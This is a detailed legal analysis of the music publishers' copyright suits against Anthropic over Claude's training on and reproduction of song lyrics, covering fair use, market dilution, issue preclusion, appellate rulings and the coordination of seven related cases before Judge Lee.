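Anthropic answered the publishers' March motion for summary judgment with its own on 20 April. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Anthropic copied the publishers' lyrics to build a competing product. Spotify, Apple Music and Genius pay to display lyrics, and LyricFind and Musixmatch sublicense them to Google and others. Someone who gets a song's lyrics from Claude has less reason to use these services.

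The publishers' investigators say they got Claude to produce exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs, and linguistics expert Robert Leonard confirmed the overlap. The publishers also quote Dario Amodei's testimony that it is "against the law" for AI models to output copyrighted content.

The publishers rely mainly on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). The Supreme Court held that licensing Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince to a magazine was not transformative, because the photograph he worked from served much the same purpose. Under *Warhol*, a court looks at the specific use in dispute and weighs any difference in purpose against how commercial the use is. The publishers therefore argue that Judge Lee should consider what Anthropic did with lyrics, not everything Claude can do. In August they said Anthropic could not argue "with a straight face" that it copied "American Pie"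 to teach Claude to write computer code, according to MLex's *Music publishers say Claude AI does not 'transform' copied lyrics* (2026).

Anthropic says it collected the lyrics as part of web text and trained Claude on them along with billions of other copyrighted works (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). It argues that this training gives Claude abilities far beyond the text, such as reasoning and coding (MLex, *Claude transforms music lyrics it learned from, Anthropic says in US case*, 2026). It also compares the training to people learning from what they read (Konnath, *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight*, 2026).

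The outcome may depend on which of these descriptions Judge Lee accepts. The training run as a whole had a general purpose, but the most obvious thing a model learns from lyrics is how to produce lyrics. *Warhol* favours the publishers' narrower question. Nobody can easily show what one song contributed to a model trained on billions of works, and that uncertainty should hurt Anthropic more, because a defendant has to prove fair use.

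Anthropic argues that users cause any copying in Claude's answers, and says in support that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts in evidence. The publishers reply that Anthropic chose what to copy for training and that Claude sometimes produced their lyrics when nobody had asked for them. Their reply is good for unrequested lyrics but weaker when a user asks for a song's full lyrics.

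### Market dilution and Kadrey v. Meta

Market dilution is the theory that an AI model can harm the market for the works it was trained on by generating huge numbers of competing works, even if none of them copies an original. Judge Vince Chhabria endorsed the theory in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025, in a suit by 13 authors over Meta's language models. He wrote that dilution "will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor" and therefore the fair use dispute as a whole.

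Meta still won because the authors offered so little evidence of dilution. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the court as saying that training is "usually not fair use" but that "poor lawyering" saved Meta. Judge Alsup had rejected a similar theory in *Bartz* two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Neither decision binds Judge Lee.

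The publishers in the 2023 case have tried to supply the evidence the authors lacked. Streaming services divide a fixed pool of royalties according to how often people play each song, so a song with AI-written lyrics takes money from the others. An advertiser could ask Claude for a jingle instead of paying a songwriter. The publishers also quote interviews Anthropic collected, in which creative professionals who use Claude worried about "streaming platform saturation".

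Anthropic's best evidence in reply comes from Universal, whose publishing companies are among the plaintiffs. According to PayAuthors, Universal told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The publishers can respond that the fourth fair use factor also covers the harm that would follow if everyone did what Anthropic did, and that a company of Universal's size might not notice early losses.

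The publishers have a harder problem with causation. Claude writes text, so somebody has to set its lyrics to music and release the song before it takes any royalties. Claude might also have learned to write passable lyrics from poems and old songs that are out of copyright, so the publishers need to show that training on their lyrics made a difference.

The theory also has critics outside the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it "brand-new" and speculative, according to Complete Music Update (2026). The group cited the 1984 Betamax case, in which Sony was the defendant and the Supreme Court ruled that recording television at home to watch later was fair use. Law professors Rebecca Tushnet and Edward Lee objected that the publishers were trying to extend their copyrights to "entire genres of songs". The objection is serious because copyright normally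 allows competition from songs that copy nothing. Chhabria answered that the competition counts when a company copied the originals to make it possible.

The publishers depend less on market dilution than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did, because they have evidence that Claude reproduced their works. Neither *Kadrey* nor *Bartz* involved such evidence, and Alsup said that infringing outputs would have made *Bartz* "a different case". The publishers can also point to lost fees from licensed lyrics services, a more familiar kind of market harm than dilution.

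The publishers' claim to a market in training licences is weaker, although they have licensed songs for training to two AI music companies, Udio and Klay Vision. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees of this kind. Judge Lee was also sceptical in March 2025, when she denied the publishers a preliminary injunction. She wrote that they were asking her "to define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before anyone had settled whether training needed a licence (Brittain, 2025).

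### The October hearings

Judge Lee heard the motions for a full day on 21 October. Law360 reported that she suggested "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case. At the second hearing, on 30 October, she said her "overarching concern" was that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute.

The publishers' motion separates lyrics that Claude gives on direct request, lyrics that appear in response to other prompts, and "new" lyrics that compete with the originals. Mash-ups, which mix lines from real songs with other text, fall between these categories. The judge's questions at the hearing suggest that she may assess the categories separately, but judges often ask questions to test an argument, and their remarks do not commit them to a ruling.

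If the judge decides that mash-ups are fair use, she will have to distinguish *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), which the publishers cite. In that case, the Ninth Circuit ruled that a book combining Dr. Seuss with *Star Trek* was not fair use, although its creators had defended it as a mash-up. The book borrowed heavily from Dr. Seuss without commenting on him. Anthropic could argue that Claude's mash-ups take much less from any one song, which is partly why she needs to know exactly which outputs are in dispute.

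### Whom a ruling would bind

Issue preclusion can prevent a party from contesting an issue it has already litigated and lost. The issue must be the same in both cases, and the first court's judgment must have depended on deciding it. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let new plaintiffs use this rule against a defendant that had lost to someone else. The Securities and Exchange Commission had proved that Parklane issued a misleading statement to its shareholders, and shareholders could rely on that finding in their own suit for damages.

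Judges can refuse to apply the rule where it would be unfair. One example in *Parklane* is a plaintiff who could easily have joined the first case but waited to see who won. Anthropic could argue that Sony and Warner did this, since they were free to sue in 2023. Sony and Warner can reply that they sued before any fair use ruling in the publishers' case and took the risk that Anthropic would win.

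Another example is an earlier judgment in the defendant's favour on the same issue. Anthropic would point to *Bartz*, but Alsup's ruling on training concerned books, and the case settled before a final judgment on fair use. Anthropic would have difficulty arguing that it had too little reason to fight the 2023 case, because it has called fair use the "core issue".

Timing could be a bigger obstacle for Sony and Warner. Issue preclusion normally requires a final judgment, and a ruling against Anthropic on fair use would still leave damages to decide. Courts sometimes accept a ruling made before final judgment if it is firm enough, but Judge Lee could prefer to wait. If Anthropic settled with Universal, Concord and ABKCO in the meantime, Sony and Warner might never have a final judgment to use.

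The rule is much less useful to Anthropic because it generally binds only the parties to the first case. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), an aircraft enthusiast sued for government records about a vintage plane and lost. A friend then sued for the same records with the same lawyer. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the theory that the enthusiast had been his friend's "virtual representative". It recognised exceptions, such as for a person who agreed to be bound, controlled the first case or is suing as the loser's agent.

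Under *Taylor*, sharing a law firm with the 2023 plaintiffs is not enough to bind Sony and Warner to a ruling in that case. Anthropic would need evidence that Sony and Warner directed the earlier case or are now acting for its plaintiffs. The National Music Publishers' Association was among several industry groups that submitted a supporting brief in March, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, but such a brief would not prove that Sony and Warner directed the case.

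| Later case | If Anthropic loses an issue in the 2023 case | If Anthropic wins it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 case | Plaintiffs could rely on the ruling | Binds the publishers that were in both cases, and probably their affiliates |
| BMG case | BMG could ask to rely on it | Probably does not bind BMG, despite its merger with Concord |
| Round Hill case | Round Hill could ask to rely on it | Does not bind Round Hill |
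| Sony and Warner case | Sony and Warner could ask to rely on it | Does not bind Sony or Warner |

The January plaintiffs therefore have more to lose from the ruling than Sony and Warner do, even though their complaints are so similar.

### Appeals and the Third Circuit's ruling in Ross

A trial judge's ruling does not bind her in later cases. A published decision by the Ninth Circuit would bind Judge Lee and every other federal trial judge in California, so an appeal in the 2023 case could matter more to Sony and Warner than her own ruling. Appeals normally wait for a final judgment, but a trial judge can ask the appeals court to take an important legal question early.

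That is how *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* became the first case on AI training and fair use to reach a US appeals court. Ross had used thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which summarise points of law, to train a rival legal search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defence on 29 September 2026. The ruling covered 2,243 headnotes, according to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026).

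*Ross* does not bind courts in California, and Ross's search engine found existing court opinions instead of generating text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit emphasised that the case was not about generative AI, and its *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the court called it an "ordinary copyright case".

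Even so, the decision helps the music publishers, who had relied on the trial court's ruling in *Ross* when they asked for summary judgment. Brinsa reads the appeal decision as depending on what Ross built the model to do, and the publishers want Judge Lee to ask a similar question. But Ross competed directly with Westlaw, while lyrics are a small part of what people use Claude for.

Opinion on the ruling is divided. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a "disservice to fair use".

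No other federal appeals court is known to have decided whether AI training is fair use. On 1 September, the Justice Department told the New York court hearing the copyright suits against OpenAI that training language models is fair use, which is Anthropic's general position. The department also argued that courts should separate training from any infringing outputs, according to *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026). Judge Lee does not have to follow that view, but she could use it to rule for Anthropic on training without excusing any infringement in Claude's answers.

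### If training on lyrics is fair use

A win for Anthropic on training would seriously weaken the largest part of Sony and Warner's case. Their chances of avoiding the same result would depend on why Anthropic won. If Judge Lee found too little evidence of market harm, as Chhabria did, Sony and Warner could bring their own economists and royalty figures. Chhabria stressed that his decision affected only the 13 authors in that case. If Lee instead held that copyright law does not recognise market dilution, better evidence would not help, and they would probably need the Ninth Circuit to disagree with her.

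Sony and Warner could also argue that their facts differ. The lyrics in the 2023 case came from web text, whereas Sony and Warner allege an indirect link between the pirated books and a commercial Claude model. The argument would be strongest for songs they can trace to a torrented songbook.

The ruling could also damage the publishers' copyright management information (CMI) claim. Two days after his fair use decision, Chhabria rejected the authors' CMI claim because Meta could not have been hiding infringement if its copying was lawful. Judge Lee could apply the same reasoning to notices that Anthropic removed from training data.

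If Sony and Warner were left with only the torrenting claims, the possible damages would be much smaller. Even 1,000 torrented songs would bring at most $150 million.

### If training is not fair use

Even if Anthropic lost the 2023 case, Sony and Warner Chappell would still have to prove that they own each song and that Anthropic trained Claude on it.

Anthropic would also argue that the fair use issue is not identical in the two cases. Its purpose in training on lyrics was probably the same whoever owned the songs, but the fourth fair use factor concerns the market for particular works. Judge Lee could apply issue preclusion to the earlier finding about Anthropic's purpose and hear new evidence on market harm. Sony and Warner probably license lyrics in much the same market as Universal, so Anthropic would need to explain why the result should differ.

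Damages would also remain undecided. A company can lose on fair use without having infringed wilfully, and Anthropic could cite *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as evidence that its legal position was reasonable. Both decisions came in 2025, so they would be weaker evidence of what Anthropic believed when it trained the earlier models. If the infringement was not wilful, the maximum for 20,000 songs would fall to $600 million. That would still be a strong reason to settle, although Anthropic would almost certainly appeal first.

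### If the answer depends on the type of output

Judge Lee's questions in October make a split ruling a real possibility. She could find, for example, that training is fair use but that Claude infringes when it reproduces a whole lyric on request. Sony and Warner could use such a ruling for the six songs for which they have examples, but only if she also found that Anthropic, not the user, caused the copying.

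They would then need similar evidence for many more songs. The publishers in the 2023 case collected an output for each of their 499 songs, but doing that for tens of thousands would be an enormous task. New examples are also harder to find now. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to maintain guardrails against reproducing lyrics, as Music Business Worldwide reported. The guardrails do not excuse earlier copying.

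A ruling that mash-ups are fair use would weaken Sony and Warner's objections to lyrics "in the style of" particular songwriters, because such lyrics usually take even less from the originals than a mash-up does. It would do less harm to the claims based on their examples, which show Claude reproducing existing lyrics.

Judge Lee could also deny both sides summary judgment and leave fair use for trial. Sony and Warner would then have no finding to rely on, but they would learn which facts she considers disputed and could gather evidence on those facts.

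### Torrenting and newer Claude models

The torrenting claims are not part of the 2023 case, so no ruling there can decide them, though Judge Lee's reasoning could influence them. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of the training they were meant for and found them fair use too, but Alsup judged Anthropic's pirate library separately from training. If Judge Lee finds that training on lyrics is fair use, Anthropic will have reason to ask her to treat the downloads as Chhabria did.

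That argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's denial that it trained its commercial models on the pirated books, which would make it hard to justify the downloads as a necessary step in building Claude. The argument also would not easily cover uploading, since sending pieces of a songbook to strangers does not train a model. The uploading claim in *Kadrey* survived the fair use ruling.

The newer Claude models in Sony and Warner's suit are also outside the 2023 case. If Anthropic still trains on lyrics in much the same way, Judge Lee's reasoning about the purpose of that training should apply to the newer models too, but her findings on market harm may not. Stronger guardrails should keep Claude from replacing as many licensed lyrics pages, which helps Anthropic. But a better model can also write more convincing songs, which would strengthen the publishers' argument about market dilution.

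## What the court has done to coordinate the cases

Judge Lee now has every music copyright suit against Anthropic, including Sony and Warner's, but no order consolidating any of them has become public. She is having the 2023 case go first on fair use and the January 2026 case go first on whether the newer complaints state valid claims. Sony and Warner have agreed to a first phase of discovery timed around the fair use ruling.

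### One judge for seven cases

On 18 February 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California moved the January case from Judge Rita Lin to Judge Lee. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores minor win as Judge Lee deems Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026) called this a small victory for Anthropic, which had wanted the two cases related. Motions set for hearing before Judge Lin needed new dates, but most other deadlines stayed in force.

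Judge Lee took over the BMG case by 24 April and the Round Hill case by 2 September, about a week after Anthropic asked her to. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee relates Sony Music v. Anthropic to Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026) reported on 9 September that she had related the Sony and Warner case to the Concord case too, 12 days after the publishers filed it. The site had predicted this when the publishers sued.

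In the autumn, the music publisher Reservoir Media Management and ABG EPE IP, which holds rights connected with Elvis Presley, each filed another suit. Judge Lee related both, which gave her seven music cases against Anthropic and 11 AI copyright cases in all, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. One of the two is probably the suit by a "music holdings company" that Law360 reported in October.

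### The pause of April 2026

In February the parties to the 2023 case agreed to a summary judgment hearing on 15 July, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026). On 24 April Judge Lee postponed the hearing to 21 October and paused the three cases then before her for about 90 days. Chat GPT Is Eating the World noted that she did this on her own initiative. Anthropic had asked her to pause only the January case.

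Two developments had complicated the judge's schedule. That same week, the publishers in the 2023 case had tried to drop their claims over infringement by Claude's users, just as Anthropic was seeking summary judgment on those claims. The judge had also received two more cases in two months, both of which overlapped with the first. In the order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said a temporary stay would save work and help the parties coordinate.

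The judge refused the indefinite stay Anthropic wanted in the January case because she expected it to delay an overall resolution. The January case also included claims that were not in the 2023 case, and she thought discovery on those should go ahead whatever happened in the older case. The same reasoning counts against a stay of the Sony and Warner suit, which makes the same torrenting claims. But Anthropic did get a few more months to respond to the January complaint, until 3 August.

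Anthropic's request also persuaded her that the number of songs in the January case was a problem. She asked both sides to consider starting with "prioritized or representative works" and leaving the rest for later, which lawyers call a bellwether plan. A trial over 200 songs, for example, could show how often the publishers can prove ownership and what a jury would award for each song. Both sides could then estimate the damages for the other 20,000.

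A bellwether plan would work equally well for Sony and Warner's suit, because they are suing over tens of thousands of songs. Choosing the sample would be the hard part, since the publishers would prefer famous songs with complete paperwork, while Anthropic would look for songs with gaps in their registration or ownership records. A random sample would be fairer and more useful for predicting the value of the rest. The results would not decide who owns the other songs unless both sides agreed. The parties' proposals were due on 22 May, but Judge Lee is not known to have adopted one.

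She also told the parties in all three cases to report jointly on how likely ownership disputes were, when to resolve them, and whether she could rule on summary judgment in the 2023 case first. The October hearing went ahead, so ownership disputes evidently did not delay it.

In the order, Judge Lee pointed out that the publishers had used the wrong procedure to drop their claims over Claude's users. A notice of voluntary dismissal can end a whole case but cannot remove individual claims. The publishers so filed an amended complaint without those claims, according to McKool Smith, a law firm that tracks AI cases.

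She had also noticed a nearly identical vicarious infringement claim in the January complaint, and told the two sides to discuss dropping it too. The publishers dropped it with her approval, as Wieduwilt reported in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*.

### The September conference and later schedules

Judge Lee scheduled the 2 September status conference to discuss coordinating the 2023, January and BMG cases, according to Anthropic. As of 5 December 2026, there is no known public account of what she decided there. Her later orders give a better idea of how she intends to manage the cases.

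After partially dismissing the January case in November, the US District Court for the Northern District of California set a schedule for the publishers to file a new complaint that fixes the problems discussed at the hearing. Anthropic is expected to respond with another motion to dismiss. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, Judge Lee then granted the parties' request to pause further amendments and motions to dismiss in the more recent music cases until she decides that motion.

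The pause almost certainly covers Sony and Warner's suit, because it is recent and closely resembles the January case. That would explain why Anthropic and the two founders are not known to have responded to the complaint. It is less clear whether the pause covers BMG's case, because Anthropic had already asked Judge Lee to dismiss part of it.

This arrangement benefits Sony and Warner because they can see which allegations satisfy Judge Lee and then revise their own complaint to match, but it also delays their case. They have less reason than Round Hill to worry about how well someone else argues the point, because their lead law firm also represents the January plaintiffs. Judge Lee took three months to rule on the August motions, so at the same pace her next ruling would probably not come before the spring of 2027.

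Sony, Round Hill and Anthropic have since filed a joint case management statement agreeing to "Phase I discovery" coordinated with the expected fair use ruling in the 2023 case. Judge Lee is not known to have approved the plan. Torrenting and song ownership would be sensible subjects for the first phase, because Sony and Warner will need evidence on both regardless of who wins on fair use. Expensive work on market harm could wait until Judge Lee has explained what kind of evidence counts.

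| Case | Position in early December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 case | Summary judgment argued in October | Ruling on fair use; no trial date known |
| January 2026 case | Partly dismissed | New complaint, then a likely motion to dismiss |
| BMG case | Anthropic's motion for partial dismissal pending | Hearing set for 24 February 2027, unless the pause applies |
| Round Hill case | Motions to dismiss probably paused | Phase I discovery, if Judge Lee approves |
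| Sony and Warner case | Motions to dismiss almost certainly paused | Phase I discovery, if Judge Lee approves |
| Reservoir and ABG EPE cases | Motions to dismiss probably paused | Ruling on the new January complaint |

Judge Lee has no deadline for her fair use ruling. In April, the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World assumed that she would need about two months after the hearing, which would put the ruling in late December. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both took less than two months to rule in the book cases, but the blog warned that her decision could easily slip into 2027.

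### What each further step would change for Sony and Warner

If cases share a question of law or fact, Rule 42(a) lets Judge Lee consolidate them or issue other orders that avoid unnecessary cost or delay. The seven music cases easily meet that requirement, since they all involve whether Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on lyrics. Whether the savings would justify the cases' loss of independence is a harder question.

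Shared discovery would help Sony and Warner the most while requiring them to give up the least. Their lead lawyers have already seen Anthropic's confidential documents in the 2023 case, but courts usually issue protective orders that stop lawyers from using such material in other cases. Judge Lee could allow them to use it in this one. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the Ninth Circuit strongly favoured giving parties in related litigation access to existing discovery.

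She could also coordinate the depositions. A witness can be deposed for only one seven-hour day in each case unless the parties agree or the judge orders otherwise. Benjamin Mann could answer questions from every group of publishers in one longer session, which would spare him several appearances and reduce the risk of inconsistent testimony. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who has handled discovery disputes in the 2023 case, is also assigned to the January and BMG cases, so one judge could settle disputes over these arrangements.

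**Consolidation for pretrial work** would go further. Judge Lee could set a single schedule, require joint briefs and perhaps appoint lead lawyers to speak for all the publishers. Sony and Warner would lose less than the others, because their lead firm would be the obvious candidate. BMG and Round Hill chose different lawyers and would have more reason to object. Sony and Warner would still have to compromise on experts and on which songs to put forward first, and disputes that concern only another publisher could delay them.

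**A joint trial** makes most sense for the torrenting claims in the January case and the Sony and Warner case. Both concern the same downloads and the same three defendants, so having one jury decide what Mann and Dario Amodei did would avoid conflicting findings. Judge Lee could leave song ownership and damages for later, because Rule 42(b) allows separate trials of separate issues. Trying everything together would be far harder, since the two suits may cover more than 40,000 songs in total. Adding the 2023 case would make little sense, because it has no torrenting claims and is much closer to trial.

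Under *Hall v. Hall*, the suits would remain separate cases even if they were fully consolidated. The judge in *Hall* tried two suits together, then entered judgment in one and ordered a new trial in the other, and the loser of the finished case could appeal immediately. If Judge Lee consolidated these cases and the 2023 case ended first, the losing side could appeal to the Ninth Circuit while Sony and Warner's claims were still pending. Sony and Warner would receive their own judgment and could appeal it.

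The court already partly uses a lead case with the others paused. Judge Lee could extend this arrangement by stopping all discovery in the Sony and Warner case until she has ruled on fair use, or until an appeal is over. That would save money if Anthropic won, but it would delay the torrenting claims, which the fair use ruling cannot decide. The pause also would not make the result binding on Sony and Warner. Anthropic could ask them to accept the outcome of the 2023 case in exchange for a pause, but they would give up a valuable chance to argue fair use again with their own evidence.

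**Joint settlement talks** could take place without consolidation. The Northern District has its own mediation programme, and the February order left the programme's deadlines in force. Anthropic would have good reason to negotiate with all the publishers together, because a deal with only one part-owner of a song leaves it open to claims from the others. But each publisher would decide for itself whether to accept a deal. Round Hill did not sound interested in settling when it sued. Its lawyer said they looked forward to arguing "in front of a jury", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill sues Suno and Anthropic for up to $1bn apiece*.

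### Why the cases do not need the multidistrict panel

When similar suits are pending in different federal districts, a national panel of seven judges can send them all to one judge for pretrial work, a process called multidistrict litigation (MDL). The panel has no role here because the music publishers' cases are already in one district, where the local rule on related cases achieves the same thing more quickly.

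The copyright suits against OpenAI did need the panel, since authors and news organisations had sued in both New York and California. In April 2025 the panel sent the California cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Williams and Csathy, in *Updates on Key Media and Entertainment Generative AI Infringement Cases*, count twelve cases in the group that year. A suit that the publisher Ziff Davis filed in Delaware later joined the group. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) marks transfers between districts.

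Judge Lee can try any of the seven music cases herself, separately or together, because six began in her district and the 2023 case was permanently transferred there from Nashville. In multidistrict litigation, by contrast, the judge normally has to send each transferred case back to its original district for trial, as the Supreme Court held in *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998).

The panel could become relevant if, for example, another publisher sued Anthropic in New York. But Anthropic would probably first ask the judge there for an ordinary transfer to California, since that worked in Nashville.

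### The likeliest form of coordination

Judge Lee has not said how she will try the cases, but her orders suggest that she will keep the suits separate and decide common questions in whichever case reaches them first. She related every music case that came to her, but there is no sign that she has proposed merging any of them. Her pause on motions to dismiss also suggests that she wants to avoid deciding the same objection seven times. The parties asked for that pause and have agreed on a first phase of discovery, so none of them seems eager to consolidate.

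A long halt to the Sony and Warner case looks unlikely, given the judge's reasons for refusing one in the January case. A sample of songs looks much more likely, because she raised the idea when the January case was the only one of its size, and she now has two cases that large.

Consolidation could become more attractive once the January case and the Sony and Warner case approach trial. Two trials about the same LibGen download would be wasteful, and the publishers would have little reason to object to a joint trial because they already share a lead law firm. Anthropic might object that a jury would be harsher after hearing from Sony, Warner, Universal and Concord together.
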